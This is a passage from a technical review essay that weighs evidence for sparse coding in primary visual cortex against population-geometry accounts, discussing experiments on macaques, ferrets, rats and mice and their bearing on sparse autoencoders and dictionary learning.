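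This is what sparse coding predicts if neighbouring neurons compete to account for an image. However, Sachdev and colleagues describe two later experiments that recorded from inside V1 neurons, and their results suggest different causes. In one, which used naturalistic stimuli, larger stimuli increased inhibition, as competition within V1 would. In the other, which used gratings, excitation and inhibition fell together. That could happen if V1 received less input from the thalamus, with no competition among its neurons.

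Most other early measurements, including those Tolhurst, Smyth and Thompson made in ferret V1 in 2009, came from anaesthetised animals. Berkes and colleagues cite this work as one of two studies on the disputed question of whether high sparseness reflects an optimal code or is only a by-product of selective neurons.

Researchers have to record many neurons at once to measure population sparseness directly. Tang, Zhang and colleagues did this in two awake macaques (*Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer*, 2018). They used a protein that makes active neurons glow, and imaged a square of cortex 0.85 millimetres wide in layer 2, near the surface. The monkeys kept their eyes still while viewing 2,250 patches of natural scenes, each shown at least three times for one second. In one monkey 1,225 neurons responded to the images, and in the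 other 982.

Tang and colleagues counted a response as strong if it exceeded half of the neuron's peak response. On average, an image strongly drove 6.0 neurons in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second, or 0.49% and 0.42% of the total. A neuron responded strongly to an average of 0.49% of the images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second.

The two averages must match, because both count the same pairs of neuron and image and divide by the same number of possible pairs. The researchers treat the match as evidence that population and lifetime sparseness are comparable, but the averages would match even if all the neurons responded to the same few images and were silent for the rest. Better evidence for population sparseness is that, for each image, a few neurons responded far more strongly than the others.

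The figure of 0.5% also depends on the number of images. If a neuron's responses are exponentially distributed, the largest of $M$ responses will be roughly $\ln M$ times the average, and the share above half that maximum will be roughly $e^{-(\ln M)/2}=1/\sqrt{M}$. This is about 2% for 2,250 images but 0.1% for a million. The neurons that Tang and colleagues imaged were therefore about four times sparser than the exponential benchmark, which is a real difference but a smaller one than "0.5%" suggests. Using a different criterion, Stringer and colleagues found that 13.4% of cells in mouse V1 responded strongly to an image.

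Tang and colleagues also tested how much information the strongest responses carry. They trained a decoder to tell which of the 2,250 images a monkey was seeing. Guessing would be right 0.04% of the time.

| Responses given to the decoder | Accuracy, first monkey | Accuracy, second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% | 38% |
| Only the strongest 0.5% | 28% | 21% |
| All except the strongest 0.5% | about half of the full accuracy | about half of the full accuracy |
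| All except the strongest 5% | close to zero | close to zero |

A very small number of responses thus carries about half of the decodable information, and the rest is spread widely. Reaching 99% of the full accuracy required the strongest 40% of responses in the first monkey and 30% in the second. When Tang and colleagues ranked responses relative to each neuron's own peak, half of the full accuracy required the top 1.5%, three times as many as before. If later brain areas use the weaker responses too, a description that keeps only the strong ones leaves out part of the code.

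All these monkeys held their gaze still, which animals rarely do for long. Ito, Joana and colleagues (2022), in *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1*, recorded 217 V1 neurons in two macaques that first fixated while an image appeared and then looked around it freely. Only 53% of the neurons responded when the image appeared, but 86% responded when the eyes landed on a new part of it. Neither contrast nor the strength of edges in the receptive field explained the difference. Lifetime sparseness was also higher during free viewing, but the increase was significant only in the upper layers.

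During free viewing, more neurons took part at some point, while those in the upper layers became more selective in when they responded. Selectivity and the number of participating neurons therefore need separate measurements. Tang and colleagues found sparse responses in layer 2, which is one of these upper layers, so their figure may not hold for V1 as a whole.

### Ferrets, rats and a reply

If learning in V1 optimises sparseness, activity should become sparser as a young animal gains visual experience. Berkes and colleagues first checked this in a standard sparse coding model, where all three measures of sparseness rose steadily during learning. They then recorded from V1 with 16 electrodes in each of 15 ferrets, aged from 29 or 30 days, when the eyes open, to 151 days, when the animals are adult. Each ferret watched scenes from a movie for 25 minutes in total.

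Sparseness fell with age on every measure. The rank correlation with age was −0.65 for lifetime sparseness, −0.75 for population sparseness and −0.79 for activity sparseness. (A rank correlation of −1 would mean that every older animal had a lower value than every younger one.) Neurons also fired less independently as the animals aged. Berkes and colleagues compared the actual patterns of joint activity with those expected if each neuron fired independently, and the difference grew with age (correlation 0.73). They think this growing dependence explains the fall in population sparseness.

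In their model, weakening the connections between units made activity less sparse. Their second experiment tested this in animals using the anaesthetic isoflurane, which at low concentrations appears to disrupt signals within the cortex while leaving its visual input mostly intact. If the cortical code is optimised for sparseness, activity should therefore be sparsest in awake animals and become less sparse under anaesthesia.

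Berkes and colleagues recorded 39 units in three rats, awake and at four depths of anaesthesia, while the rats watched a film shot by someone walking through woods. All three measures of sparseness rose as the anaesthesia deepened. To check that visual signals still reached V1, they also flashed the whole screen 3.75 times per second. Responses to the flashes and background activity both weakened under deeper anaesthesia, and the ratio between them did not change significantly.

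One objection is that $TR$ may have risen under anaesthesia only because background firing fell. Losing a baseline raises $TR$ even if the responses to images stay the same, as when 10, 2, 2 and 2 become 8, 0, 0 and 0. But activity sparseness, which Berkes and colleagues describe as unaffected by such shifts, rose as well, so the lost background firing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They also defend the sensitivity of $TR$ to the baseline, because one argument for sparse codes is that they save energy, and background spikes use energy too.

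Each electrode also picked up spikes from several neurons at once. Pooling neurons hides some of their selectivity, so the measured values are lower bounds on the true sparseness. Berkes and colleagues argue that comparisons between conditions remain valid, which is reasonable as long as pooling has a similar effect at every age and depth of anaesthesia.

Two of the developers of SAILnet, the spiking network whose receptive fields resemble those of macaques, replied to the ferret result. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) showed that a sparse coding network can also lose sparseness as it learns. SAILnet's thresholds and inhibition adjust until the network settles into a final state whose sparseness depends on its settings. If the units start with high thresholds and strong mutual inhibition, the network begins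 sparser than this final state, and its sparseness falls on all three measures while it learns localized, oriented receptive fields.

Zylberberg and DeWeese imitated the ferret recordings by summing the activity of random groups of eight units. They also repeated the simulation starting with lower thresholds and weaker inhibition. This time sparseness rose, and the network ended up with similar receptive fields and sparseness.

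Olshausen and Field's original model behaved the same way when Zylberberg and DeWeese changed only the size of the initial atoms. Small atoms need large coefficients to reconstruct an image. Larger coefficients incur a larger activity penalty, so units that would improve the reconstruction only slightly stay nearly inactive. As the atoms grow, smaller coefficients are enough and more units become active, which makes the activity less sparse. Activity becomes sparser over time if the atoms start out large.

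The fall in sparseness during ferret development does not rule out sparse coding, because V1 may start out sparser than the state it develops toward. But if both rising and falling sparseness are compatible with the theory, the direction of change in young animals no longer tests it. To make it a test again, researchers would need to measure whether thresholds or inhibition in V1 are unusually high when the eyes open.

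The argument does not apply to the rats, because they were adults. Anaesthesia changed the working state of a mature cortex, so the starting point of learning is irrelevant. The main way to defend sparse coding here is to dispute how anaesthesia works, since isoflurane does more than weaken connections between V1 neurons. The sample of three animals is also small. Even so, the rat experiment is the more direct test of active competition, and its result went against the theory.

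Berkes and colleagues speculate instead that neurons become more dependent on one another because V1 learns to combine its input with signals from neighbouring neurons and higher areas. These signals could help determine what an ambiguous edge belongs to. This account shows how a code could be useful without being as sparse as possible.

### Neurons with both a preferred and a suppressive feature

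Sparseness can differ widely between neurons. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, examined this variation in recordings of 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4, a later visual area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colours. The recordings in each area came from two macaques, which saw thousands of natural images for 120 milliseconds each.

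No animal can view enough images to map a neuron's responses thoroughly, so Karantzas and colleagues trained a "digital twin" of each neuron, a model that predicts its response to any image. They kept only the neurons whose predicted responses to new images had a correlation above 0.4 with their average recorded responses. This left 443 neurons in V1 (98%) and 205 in V4 (52%). They then used the models to predict these neurons' responses to 1.2 million images.

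Karantzas and colleagues measured lifetime sparseness by skewness, which is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and high when a few responses are much stronger than the rest. Neurons in V1 and V4 ranged from highly sparse to non-sparse, with no gap in between. The researchers set the dividing line at a skewness of 2, the value for an exponential distribution. Their analysis of the non-sparse group covers 315 neurons in V1 and 168 in V4, which implies that about 71% of the V1 neurons and 82% of the V4 neurons were non-sparse.

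Neurons with a higher baseline firing rate tended to be less sparse, as measured by skewness. Adding a constant to every response lowers $TR$ but leaves skewness unchanged, so that arithmetical effect doesn't explain the trend. A neuron that fires at rest can respond to an image by firing less, which a neuron that is silent at rest can't do. Many of the non-sparse neurons fired above their baseline for one kind of image and below it for another.

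In V1, the images that excited a neuron most contained edges or gratings, as expected. The images that suppressed it most also had a consistent structure, but differed from the preferred ones in orientation, coarseness, texture or the position of light and dark bands. Standard models of V1 neurons do not reproduce this result. A simulated simple cell responded least to its preferred pattern with the bands shifted, and a simulated complex cell responded least to a mixture of unrelated images.

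Karantzas and colleagues used a model trained on human judgements of similarity to check that each group of images had something in common. In V1, the most exciting images were significantly more alike than random ones for 293 of the 315 non-sparse neurons, and the most suppressive images were for 281. In the recordings, the test image with the lowest predicted response usually brought a non-sparse neuron's firing below the baseline. For sparse neurons, the response model could not predict which image would give the weakest response, since most images left these neurons near their baseline.

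The same pattern appeared in mice, in V1 and two neighbouring visual areas. In both species, images that strongly excited or suppressed one neuron tended to strongly affect others too, sometimes in the opposite direction. The features that excite neurons and those that suppress them therefore seem to come from a common set.

The journal eLife published its reviews with an earlier version of the study by Karantzas and colleagues, from June 2026. The editors' assessment was very favourable and called the evidence compelling, but the reviewers had raised several reservations:

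- The models predicted only about half of the V4 neurons well, which one reviewer thought was enough to cast doubt on the V4 results.
- It was unclear what distinguishes the suppressive features or how the suppression arises.
- Earlier work had already shown that suppression can be selective, so the same reviewer doubted that "dual-feature selectivity" was a major conceptual advance.
- The predictions for the large image set had no direct check against recordings.
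- The other reviewer questioned the cut-off of 2, because the examples lay far from it on either side.

Karantzas and colleagues revised the text in response but added no new analyses. They said the cut-off was a convenience and that their main findings do not depend on it. They also acknowledged that they had not characterised how a neuron's preferred and suppressive features relate to each other. In the June version, they wrote that their conclusions rely "partially" on model predictions, and they changed this to "heavily" in the final version, from November.

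The reservation about V4 matters less for V1, where the models predicted nearly all neurons well. But the estimate that 71% of V1 neurons are non-sparse has other weaknesses. The skewness of predicted responses correlated at only 0.54 with the skewness of recorded ones. Karantzas and colleagues also made the large image set unlike natural viewing by masking each image outside the typical receptive field and giving all images the same contrast. Both steps probably make neurons look less sparse than they are in natural vision. The mask removed the surrounding stimuli that made responses sparser in Vinje and Gallant's experiment, and equal contrast removed the faint patches to which most neurons would hardly respond.

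Differences in method partly explain why these results differ from those of Tang and colleagues. Tang and colleagues imaged only layer 2, and they measured changes in brightness relative to each neuron's resting level, which hides steady baseline firing. The electrodes in the newer study sampled neurons at different depths in the cortex. A neuron can also have a skewness just below 2 and still exceed half of its peak response for only a few percent of the images.

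### The case for a denser code

Karantzas and colleagues place their results in a line of work that describes activity in visual cortex as distributed rather than strongly sparse. In that earlier work, the lifetime sparseness of V1 neurons under natural stimulation is moderate and varies widely between neighbouring neurons, and complex cells respond to a large fraction of natural images. Sparseness also does not increase from V1 to V4, although one might expect it to if later areas built increasingly specialised feature detectors.

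Baddeley and colleagues (1997) found that the spike counts of neurons in V1 and in a higher visual area were distributed roughly exponentially. For a given average firing rate, an exponential distribution has the highest possible entropy. A neuron with this distribution uses few spikes and carries information in weak and medium responses as well as strong ones. Saving energy is therefore a reason for low firing rates, but not by itself a reason for a code in which each neuron is either strongly active or silent.

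Karantzas and colleagues did not measure population sparseness in their study of dual-feature selectivity, so it does not show that population sparseness is low across V1 as a whole. They point out that broadly tuned neurons can still form a sparse population if different neurons are active for different images. They also suggest that an image that excites some neurons and suppresses others may leave total activity almost unchanged.

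The second premise is therefore true only in a weak form. Many V1 neurons are selective, and in the upper layers very few respond near their peak at any one time. But a large share of neurons give graded responses to many images, and weak responses carry information. The anaesthesia experiment also found no sign that interactions within cortex push activity towards maximal sparseness. An algorithm that assumes sparseness may still describe this activity well, but the recordings do not establish that cortex uses such an algorithm.

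### Features that are neither present nor absent

Sparse coding usually treats a feature as something that is absent from most inputs and present to some degree in a few. An SAE builds this in, since its activations are either zero or positive. A sparsely firing V1 neuron also fits this description well, because it is silent when its preferred pattern is absent and fires faster the better the input matches that pattern.

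For a neuron with two features, silence has a different meaning. As a simplified example, let $p$ be the strength of the feature that excites it and $q$ the strength of the one that suppresses it, each between 0 and 1, and let its firing rate be

$$r=10+10p-10q$$

The neuron fires at 20 when only the first feature is present and falls silent when only the second is. It fires at 10 when neither is present and also when both are present at full strength, so its activity alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Silence is strong evidence that a feature is present, and a moderate rate is the least informative response.

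Negative coefficients do not solve this problem. In Olshausen and Field's model, a negative coefficient represents the same pattern with light and dark swapped. Similarly, the simulated simple cell's least exciting image was a shifted version of its most exciting one. The recorded neurons' suppressive features differed from their preferred features in other ways, and Karantzas and colleagues found no consistent opposition between the two.

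A dictionary can still describe such a neuron if it contains one atom for $p$, with a positive entry for this neuron, and another for $q$, with a negative entry. Because other neurons combine the same features differently, one could infer from the whole population which feature is present, even when this neuron's activity is ambiguous. On this reading, the features may well be sparse, but the neuron's activity mixes them, like that of a polysemantic unit in an artificial network. This weakens the original comparison, in which a V1 neuron was the counterpart of an atom.

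Alternatively, the two features could be the ends of a single scale, with the neuron's rate representing a position along it. Treating them as separate features would then split the quantity that the neuron encodes. Karantzas and colleagues favour a graded description and tested it in V4, using each image's similarity to the neuron's most and least exciting images. Together, the two similarities explained an average of 23% of the variance in the predicted responses of non-sparse neurons, compared with 4% when random images replaced both extremes. Replacing either extreme alone also made the predictions worse, so both ends matter. But two separate features with opposite effects would produce the same result, and more than three quarters of the variance remains unexplained. To decide between the descriptions, researchers would need to test whether later areas respond to the features separately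 or only to the balance between them.

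## Population geometry as a rival account of what cortex encodes

Some neurons have firing rates that depend on several features at once. This has led some neuroscientists to think that descriptions of cortex should focus on the joint activity of the whole population and give no special place to single neurons or single features. If they are right about V1, the third premise fails, because it requires V1's code to consist of sparse elements rather than the shape of the population's response.

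### Feature detectors, cell assemblies and manifolds

Eichenbaum (2017), in *Barlow versus Hebb*, asked when neuroscientists should give up feature detectors and adopt the cell assembly as the unit of cognition. Horace Barlow thought of single neurons as feature detectors, while Donald Hebb thought the brain works with assemblies, groups of neurons that act together. Eichenbaum sided with Hebb because neurons in many areas respond to mixtures of features and change their tuning with the situation. But the areas he names are the inferotemporal cortex (a late stage of visual processing), the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, not V1.

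The geometric version of the view treats a population's activity at one moment as a point in a space with one axis per neuron, much as an activation vector is a point in a space with one axis per unit. As the stimulus varies, the point moves, and the places it can reach form a manifold (Chung and Abbott, 2021, *Neural population geometry*). The responses to all views of all dogs form one manifold, and the responses to all views of all cats form another. On this account, the visual system recognises objects by untangling their manifolds, which means rearranging them until a flat boundary separates them. A later neuron can then tell dogs from cats with a weighted sum and a threshold.

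Chung and Abbott review a theory that predicts how many manifolds such a readout can separate. The number depends on the manifolds' size, dimension and correlations. Small manifolds with few dimensions are the easiest to separate, and larger ones with few dimensions can be about as easy as smaller ones with many. The theory uses only the arrangement of the points, not the tuning of individual neurons.

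The word "manifold" is often used loosely. In *The geometry of cognition*, Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool (2026) reserve "manifold" for a shape that recurs reliably and may be curved. They use "subspace" for a flat set of axes found by a method such as principal component analysis (PCA). They also reject the idea that population and single-neuron descriptions compete. In many sensory systems, they note, tuning curves are still among the most direct descriptions of the code.

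### Mixed selectivity, and V1 as an exception

One theoretical argument for the population view is that neurons tuned to combinations of features let later neurons make distinctions they otherwise couldn't. Suppose an animal sees red and blue circles and squares, and has one neuron that fires for anything red and another that fires for any circle. A later neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of their activity can't respond only to red squares and blue circles, because if redness alone and roundness alone each cross the threshold, a red circle will too. Adding a neuron that fires only for red circles solves the problem, since the later neuron can subtract twice its activity.

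That extra neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity, meaning that its response to a combination can't be reproduced by adding separate responses. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue that populations of highly specialised neurons have low-dimensional activity, which prevents a linear readout from producing many of the responses an animal may need. Mixed selectivity raises the dimensionality, so a linear readout can produce those responses.

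A code that uses mixed neurons can still be sparse. In the example, the mixed neuron fires for one object in four and each specialised neuron fires for two in four, so the mixed neuron is the sparsest of the three. An argument against neurons that each encode one simple variable is therefore not necessarily an argument against sparse coding.

Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, surveyed how common specialisation is among 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions of mice that turned a wheel to centre a visual pattern on a screen. They estimated how strongly each neuron's activity depended on eight variables, including the side and contrast of the pattern, the animal's choice and the movement of its whiskers. They then tested whether the neurons in a region clustered by these profiles of dependence more clearly than random points with the same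 average and correlations.

Among the regions with enough neurons to test, only three passed, all of them primary sensory areas (V1, the primary auditory cortex and part of the primary somatosensory cortex). Clustering weakened with distance from sensory input (a rank correlation of −0.63), while the dimensionality of the population's activity rose (0.75). A trade-off between clustering and dimensionality makes mathematical sense, because if all neurons fall into $k$ groups with identical responses within each group, the population behaves like $k$ neurons and its activity can fill at most $k$ dimensions.

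*Upending Decades of Debate*, a 2026 press release from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute on the study's publication in *Nature*, quotes Stefano Fusi, a senior author, as saying that specialised neurons are exceptions. According to The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories*, Liam Paninski, the other senior author, says one reason earlier researchers found so many is that studies with a single electrode can overlook quieter neighbouring cells that respond to a range of stimuli.

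V1 is thus one of the regions with the strongest evidence for specialised neurons, which supports the third premise but makes V1 a poor guide to the rest of cortex. The support is also limited, because the mice saw too few kinds of image for the clusters to be evidence about edge detectors. The variables that mattered most for the clusters in V1 were contrast, whisker movement, the animal's choice and the side on which the pattern had recently been more likely to appear. In every region, including V1, a linear readout could also perform more than 90% of the possible two-way classifications of the experimental conditions, so by this measure V1 had lost little flexibility to specialisation.

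### The eigenspectrum of mouse V1

Researchers need many images as well as many neurons to learn about visual features. In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 V1 neurons at once in awake mice while the animals viewed 2,800 natural images twice each. They wanted to measure the eigenspectrum, which is the variance of the population's response along each principal component, ordered from largest to smallest.

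The repeats were necessary because neurons respond differently each time an image appears, and ordinary PCA counts this noise as variance. Stringer and colleagues used cross-validated PCA, which finds the direction $u_n$ of each component from the first showing and then estimates its variance as

$$\hat\lambda_n=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}(u_n\cdot r_s)(u_n\cdot r'_s)$$

where $r_s$ and $r'_s$ are the responses to image $s$ on the first and second showing, with the average response subtracted, and $S$ is the number of images. If a direction carries only noise, its two values for an image are unrelated, and the products average to about zero.

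The variance of the $n$th component fell roughly as $1/n$, with a fitted exponent of 1.04, so the tenth component had about a tenth of the variance of the first. Such a curve has no point where the signal stops and a researcher could discard the remaining components. The power law in V1 persisted when the images were whitened, so it was not simply a result of the power-law spectrum of natural images.

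Stringer and colleagues interpreted the exponent as a compromise. A flat spectrum means that neurons carry unrelated information, which is efficient, while a steep one means that they share information, which protects it from noise. They also proved that the spectrum cannot be too flat if the population's response is to vary smoothly with the stimulus. For stimuli that vary in $d$ dimensions, the exponent must be at least about

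$$1+\frac{2}{d}$$

A rough derivation of this bound starts with a stimulus that varies in one way, such as the direction of a grating, so the responses form a curve. The curve's $n$-th component oscillates about $n$ times as fast as the first and adds an amount proportional to $n^2\lambda_n$ to the average squared speed at which the response changes. The sum of these terms is finite only if $\lambda_n$ falls faster than $n^{-3}$, which is the bound for $d=1$. With $d$ variables, about $k^d$ components have frequencies up to $k$, so the $n$-th component has a frequency of about $n^{1/d}$. The sum of $n^{2/d}\lambda_n$ must then be finite, which gives the general bound. A code that violates it is fractal, and arbitrarily small changes in the image can produce disproportionately large changes in the response.

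Natural images vary in so many ways that $2/d$ is close to zero, and the bound is close to 1. The mouse data seemed to match this bound almost exactly. Stringer and colleagues tested the theory with stimuli of dimension 8, 4 and 1, for which the bounds are 1.25, 1.5 and 3. The spectra became steeper as the dimension fell, as the theory requires.

Only 13.4% of these neurons responded strongly to an average image, which shows that activity can be both high-dimensional and sparse. If each neuron responded to its own image and no other, the activity would be as sparse as possible, and all its components would have equal variance. Stringer's result is therefore evidence against describing V1 with only a handful of dimensions, but not against sparse features.

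### A break in the power law

Pospisil and Pillow (2025) reanalyzed the same recordings in *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex* and found that the spectrum does not follow a single power law. The problem is that although cross-validation removes noise from the variances, noise can still tilt the directions $u_n$ along which the method measures them. Suppose the true signal has variance 3 along one axis and 1 along another. If noise tilts the estimated axes by 45 degrees, the signal variance along each is 2, and the spectrum looks flatter than it is.

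Pospisil and Pillow estimated the average of the eigenvalues, the average of their squares, and so on for higher powers. These averages can be estimated without bias and without estimating individual directions. Together they show how unequal the eigenvalues are. For example, eigenvalues of 3 and 1 have the same average as 2 and 2, but the average of their squares is 5 instead of 4. They then looked for the spectrum that best matched the estimated averages.

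According to a 2024 preprint by Pospisil and Pillow, a single power law fitted badly in all seven recordings. They estimated an exponent of about 0.5 for the first ten components and about 1.2 for the rest, so the variance of later components falls faster than Stringer and colleagues thought. An exponent of 1.2 still satisfies the smoothness bound, which concerns only the far end of the spectrum, but it no longer places V1 right at the limit.

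Whether this makes V1 lower-dimensional depends on the measure. Under the new spectrum, 357 components are enough to capture 75% of the variance, compared with 902 under an exact $1/n$ law. But another common measure, the participation ratio, gives the opposite answer. It is

$$\frac{(\sum_n\lambda_n)^2}{\sum_n\lambda_n^2}$$

and equals 2 for two equal variances but 1.6 for variances of 3 and 1. On this measure V1's dimensionality was 1.68 times as high as a $1/n$ law predicts, because the first ten components are more nearly equal. In the preprint these ten accounted for about 30% of the variance. That sounds like a concentrated code, but with 10,000 components a $1/n$ law would also give the first ten about 30%. The real change is in the few hundred after them, which hold more of the remaining variance than before.

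The components, which Pospisil and Pillow call modes, were easier to study than neurons. Both classical models and deep networks predicted the modes more than 25% better than they predicted single neurons. In the preprint, the first ten modes also had on average 7.7 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a typical neuron, and some had receptive fields selective for orientation and coarseness, like those of textbook V1 cells.

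This is good evidence that a population-level description of V1 is practical, but weaker evidence that V1's code consists of modes. Adding up many neurons that share a signal averages out their separate noise, whether or not any later area computes the same sum. A mode also leaves out whatever is peculiar to each neuron, which may be the hardest part to predict. Individual modes are also hard to identify uniquely. With an exponent of 0.5, the ninth mode has only about 5% more variance than the tenth, so a small change in the data could mix the two.

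The neurons also did not look like interchangeable axes. Most neurons contributed almost nothing to a given mode, while a few contributed a great deal. In three recordings, Pospisil and Pillow could identify inhibitory neurons, and these often contributed to the modes differently from the other neurons. In one example, about 75% of the inhibitory neurons contributed positively to the second mode, compared with half of the rest. A description that keeps only the distances between responses would leave out these differences between neurons.

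Other work has not settled the dispute over the shape of the spectrum. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* describes an exponent close to 1 in macaque V1, but the estimate comes from only 166 neurons and uses the method that Pospisil and Pillow criticise. A conference abstract, *Spatial-scale invariant properties of visual cortex in mammals*, uses a different estimator and reports a power law over more than 1,000 dimensions in mice and humans.

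It is also unsettled why the exponent is near 1. Tatsukawa and Teramae (2025), in *The cortical critical power law balances energy and information*, proved that a population code can stay accurate even when it is not smooth, which weakens the argument that cortex must avoid fractal codes. They instead derive an exponent near 1 from a trade-off between energy use and coding efficiency. Saving energy is also one of the usual arguments for sparse coding, so the two theories use a similar premise to explain different properties of the same activity.

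### Human cortex and intrinsic dimension

*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (Gauthaman, Ménard and Bonner, 2025) analysed brain scans of people who had each viewed about 10,000 natural scenes several times. The variance of the responses followed a power law over almost four orders of magnitude in the number of dimensions. Gauthaman and colleagues conclude that any description with only a few dimensions discards a good deal of information about the images. They warn against comparing their exponent of about 1.6 with the mouse values, because the estimation method affects it.

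They also compared people with one another by rotating one person's responses to fit another's, since two brains have no matching voxels (the small blocks of tissue that a scanner measures). They tested the fit on images they had held back, and the responses agreed over many dimensions. Because a rotation can mix voxels freely, this agreement shows that people share a geometry, but not whether they share any preferred axes.

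The power-law shape is not specific to vision, since a region in the frontal lobe had a similar spectrum, though its signal was about ten times weaker. *Why all roads don't lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) argues that the geometry varies between stages of the human visual system, which would make it less universal than Gauthaman and colleagues' title suggests. Each voxel pools a very large number of neurons, so none of this work can show how sparse their activity is.

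All these studies count linear dimensions, but a curved surface can span many linear dimensions and still have a low intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface. The Transmitter gives the example of a printed page folded into a paper crane. PCA would find the crane's three dimensions, but reading the text requires unfolding the paper to recover the page's two. The high-dimensional responses in mouse V1 could in principle have lain on a folded surface with few intrinsic dimensions.

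Fadanni, Pacelli and colleagues (2026) tested this on Stringer's recordings in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*. Older methods for curved surfaces underestimate high dimensions because the number of data points they need grows exponentially with the dimension. Fadanni and colleagues looked at small neighbourhoods of the data, where a curved surface is nearly flat. They centred the points, scaled them to unit length, and measured the share of pairs that lay within each distance. They estimated the dimension from how this share grows with distance. This works because in high dimensions most pairs of such points are nearly at right angles, so almost all distances are close to $\sqrt2$, while in low dimensions the distances vary more.

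The responses to the 2,800 images were again high-dimensional, so folding does not explain Stringer's result. By contrast, artificial networks that the same researchers trained on 20 simple laboratory tasks had a consistently low intrinsic dimension. This suggests that intrinsic dimension depends largely on the stimuli. Thousands of varied photographs differ in many ways, and any code that preserves those differences will have a high intrinsic dimension, whether it is sparse or not.

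### One geometry on different axes

A small example shows what population geometry leaves undetermined. Suppose four stimuli each drive one of four neurons, with a response of 1 and silence from the other three. The response to the first stimulus is $(1,0,0,0)$, to the second $(0,1,0,0)$, and so on. The distance between any two responses is $\sqrt{1^2+1^2}=\sqrt2$. Now rotate the responses with the 4×4 Hadamard matrix divided by 2:

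$$Q=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The columns of $Q$ are the new responses to the four stimuli. Every neuron now responds to every stimulus with $+\tfrac12$ or $-\tfrac12$, measured from its resting rate. Any two columns differ in two places, by 1 in each, so all distances are still $\sqrt2$. Angles, the eigenspectrum and the intrinsic dimension are also unchanged. A linear readout still works if its weights $w$ are replaced with $Qw$.

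By the Treves–Rolls formula, the rotation reduces both the population sparseness for each stimulus and the lifetime sparseness from 1 to 0. But even perfectly precise measurements of distances could not distinguish the codes before and after the rotation.

The two codes would still be very different for a brain. Firing rates can't be negative, so the dense code needs a resting rate. The smallest one that works is ½, which turns the code's responses into 0s and 1s. The four neurons' total activity is then 2.5 on average, compared with 1 in the sparse code. Noise that grows with firing rate would also affect the two codes differently. In addition, each neuron applies its own threshold to its own input, and a rotation doesn't preserve this operation. These are reasons for a brain to have preferred axes, which researchers can test for only with comparisons that don't allow free rotation.

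Rotating the data doesn't hide sparse structure from a dictionary learner such as an SAE, because the atoms rotate with it. If a dictionary describes the original responses with one active atom per stimulus, the rotated dictionary describes the rotated responses with the same activations, reconstruction error and activity penalty. The four atoms are now mixtures of neurons, each as dense as the neurons' activity, but each stimulus still activates only one of them.

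So an atom is part of the geometry of the activity, in the sense that the positions of all the points contain the information needed to find it, but the eigenspectrum does not contain that information. In the example, the variance is the same in every direction in which the responses vary, so PCA cannot single out one set of axes, whereas the dictionary picks out the four response patterns. An SAE uses structure in the cloud of points that the eigenspectrum loses by averaging.

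The V1 literature often supports the claim that individual neurons fire sparsely together with the claim that population activity is composed of sparse features, but the two are separate. Receptive fields and sparse firing are properties of individual neurons, whereas a sparse dictionary requires only that the distribution of population activity have the right shape, regardless of which neurons carry it. V1 could therefore have sparse features even if its individual neurons fired densely.

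### Orientation as a set of detectors or as a circle

The rotation example involves four separate stimuli. Many of the properties that V1 neurons respond to vary continuously instead, and here the two accounts can disagree about the features themselves. The orientation $\theta$ of an edge is circular, since turning an edge by 180 degrees brings it back to where it started. A population could encode it along two axes,

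$$(\cos2\theta,\ \sin2\theta)$$

so that the responses form a flat circle. It could also use 18 neurons with preferred orientations 10 degrees apart, each responding only to a narrow range around its own, so that any edge activates one or two of them. In both codes the responses form a closed loop, with an intrinsic dimension of 1.

| | Two axes | 18 narrow detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Elements active for a typical edge | 2 of 2 | 2 of 18 |
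| Flat dimensions that the loop fills | 2 | many |
| Can a weighted sum and a threshold pick out vertical and horizontal edges, but not diagonal ones? | no | yes |

No rotation turns one of these codes into the other. On the flat circle, vertical and horizontal lie at opposite points with the diagonals between them. A straight line can cut off only one continuous arc, so it cannot separate vertical and horizontal from both diagonals. With narrow detectors, a later neuron can make that separation by adding the outputs of the vertical and horizontal detectors. Researchers can therefore distinguish the codes by the geometry of recorded activity, and V1, which has many neurons tuned to limited ranges of orientation, is closer to the narrow-detector code.

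*AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes*, a conference poster from University College London, describes mouse V1 responses to gratings in finely spaced directions. The variance of the responses fell as a power law across successive dimensions. Standard bell-shaped tuning curves predict a much faster, exponential fall and too few dimensions. The standard models must therefore omit something about the shape of individual tuning curves that affects the population geometry, which is a good reason to study individual neurons along with the population.

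A dictionary learner would tend to find detectors even if the population used the flat circle. Suppose its atoms lie evenly around the circle and their activations cannot be negative. With four atoms, at the positive and negative ends of the two axes, representing a point halfway between neighbours takes a total activity of $1/\cos45°$, or about 1.41. With 18 atoms, neighbours are 20 degrees apart, and the total in this worst case is $1/\cos10°$, or about 1.02. The penalty on activity falls with every atom added, although the reductions soon become tiny. The number of orientation features the learner finds therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, and there is no basis in the data for treating 18 as the right number.

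The positions of the atoms are also arbitrary. If all orientations are equally common, shifting every atom around the circle by the same small angle gives an equally good dictionary, and another training run could find that one instead. Only the circle that the atoms cover would pass the test of uniqueness. For such a variable, the natural unit is the whole circle, with the angle as a position on it. The same question arises for language models, where some concepts also lie on curves.

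### Where sparse and geometric accounts compete

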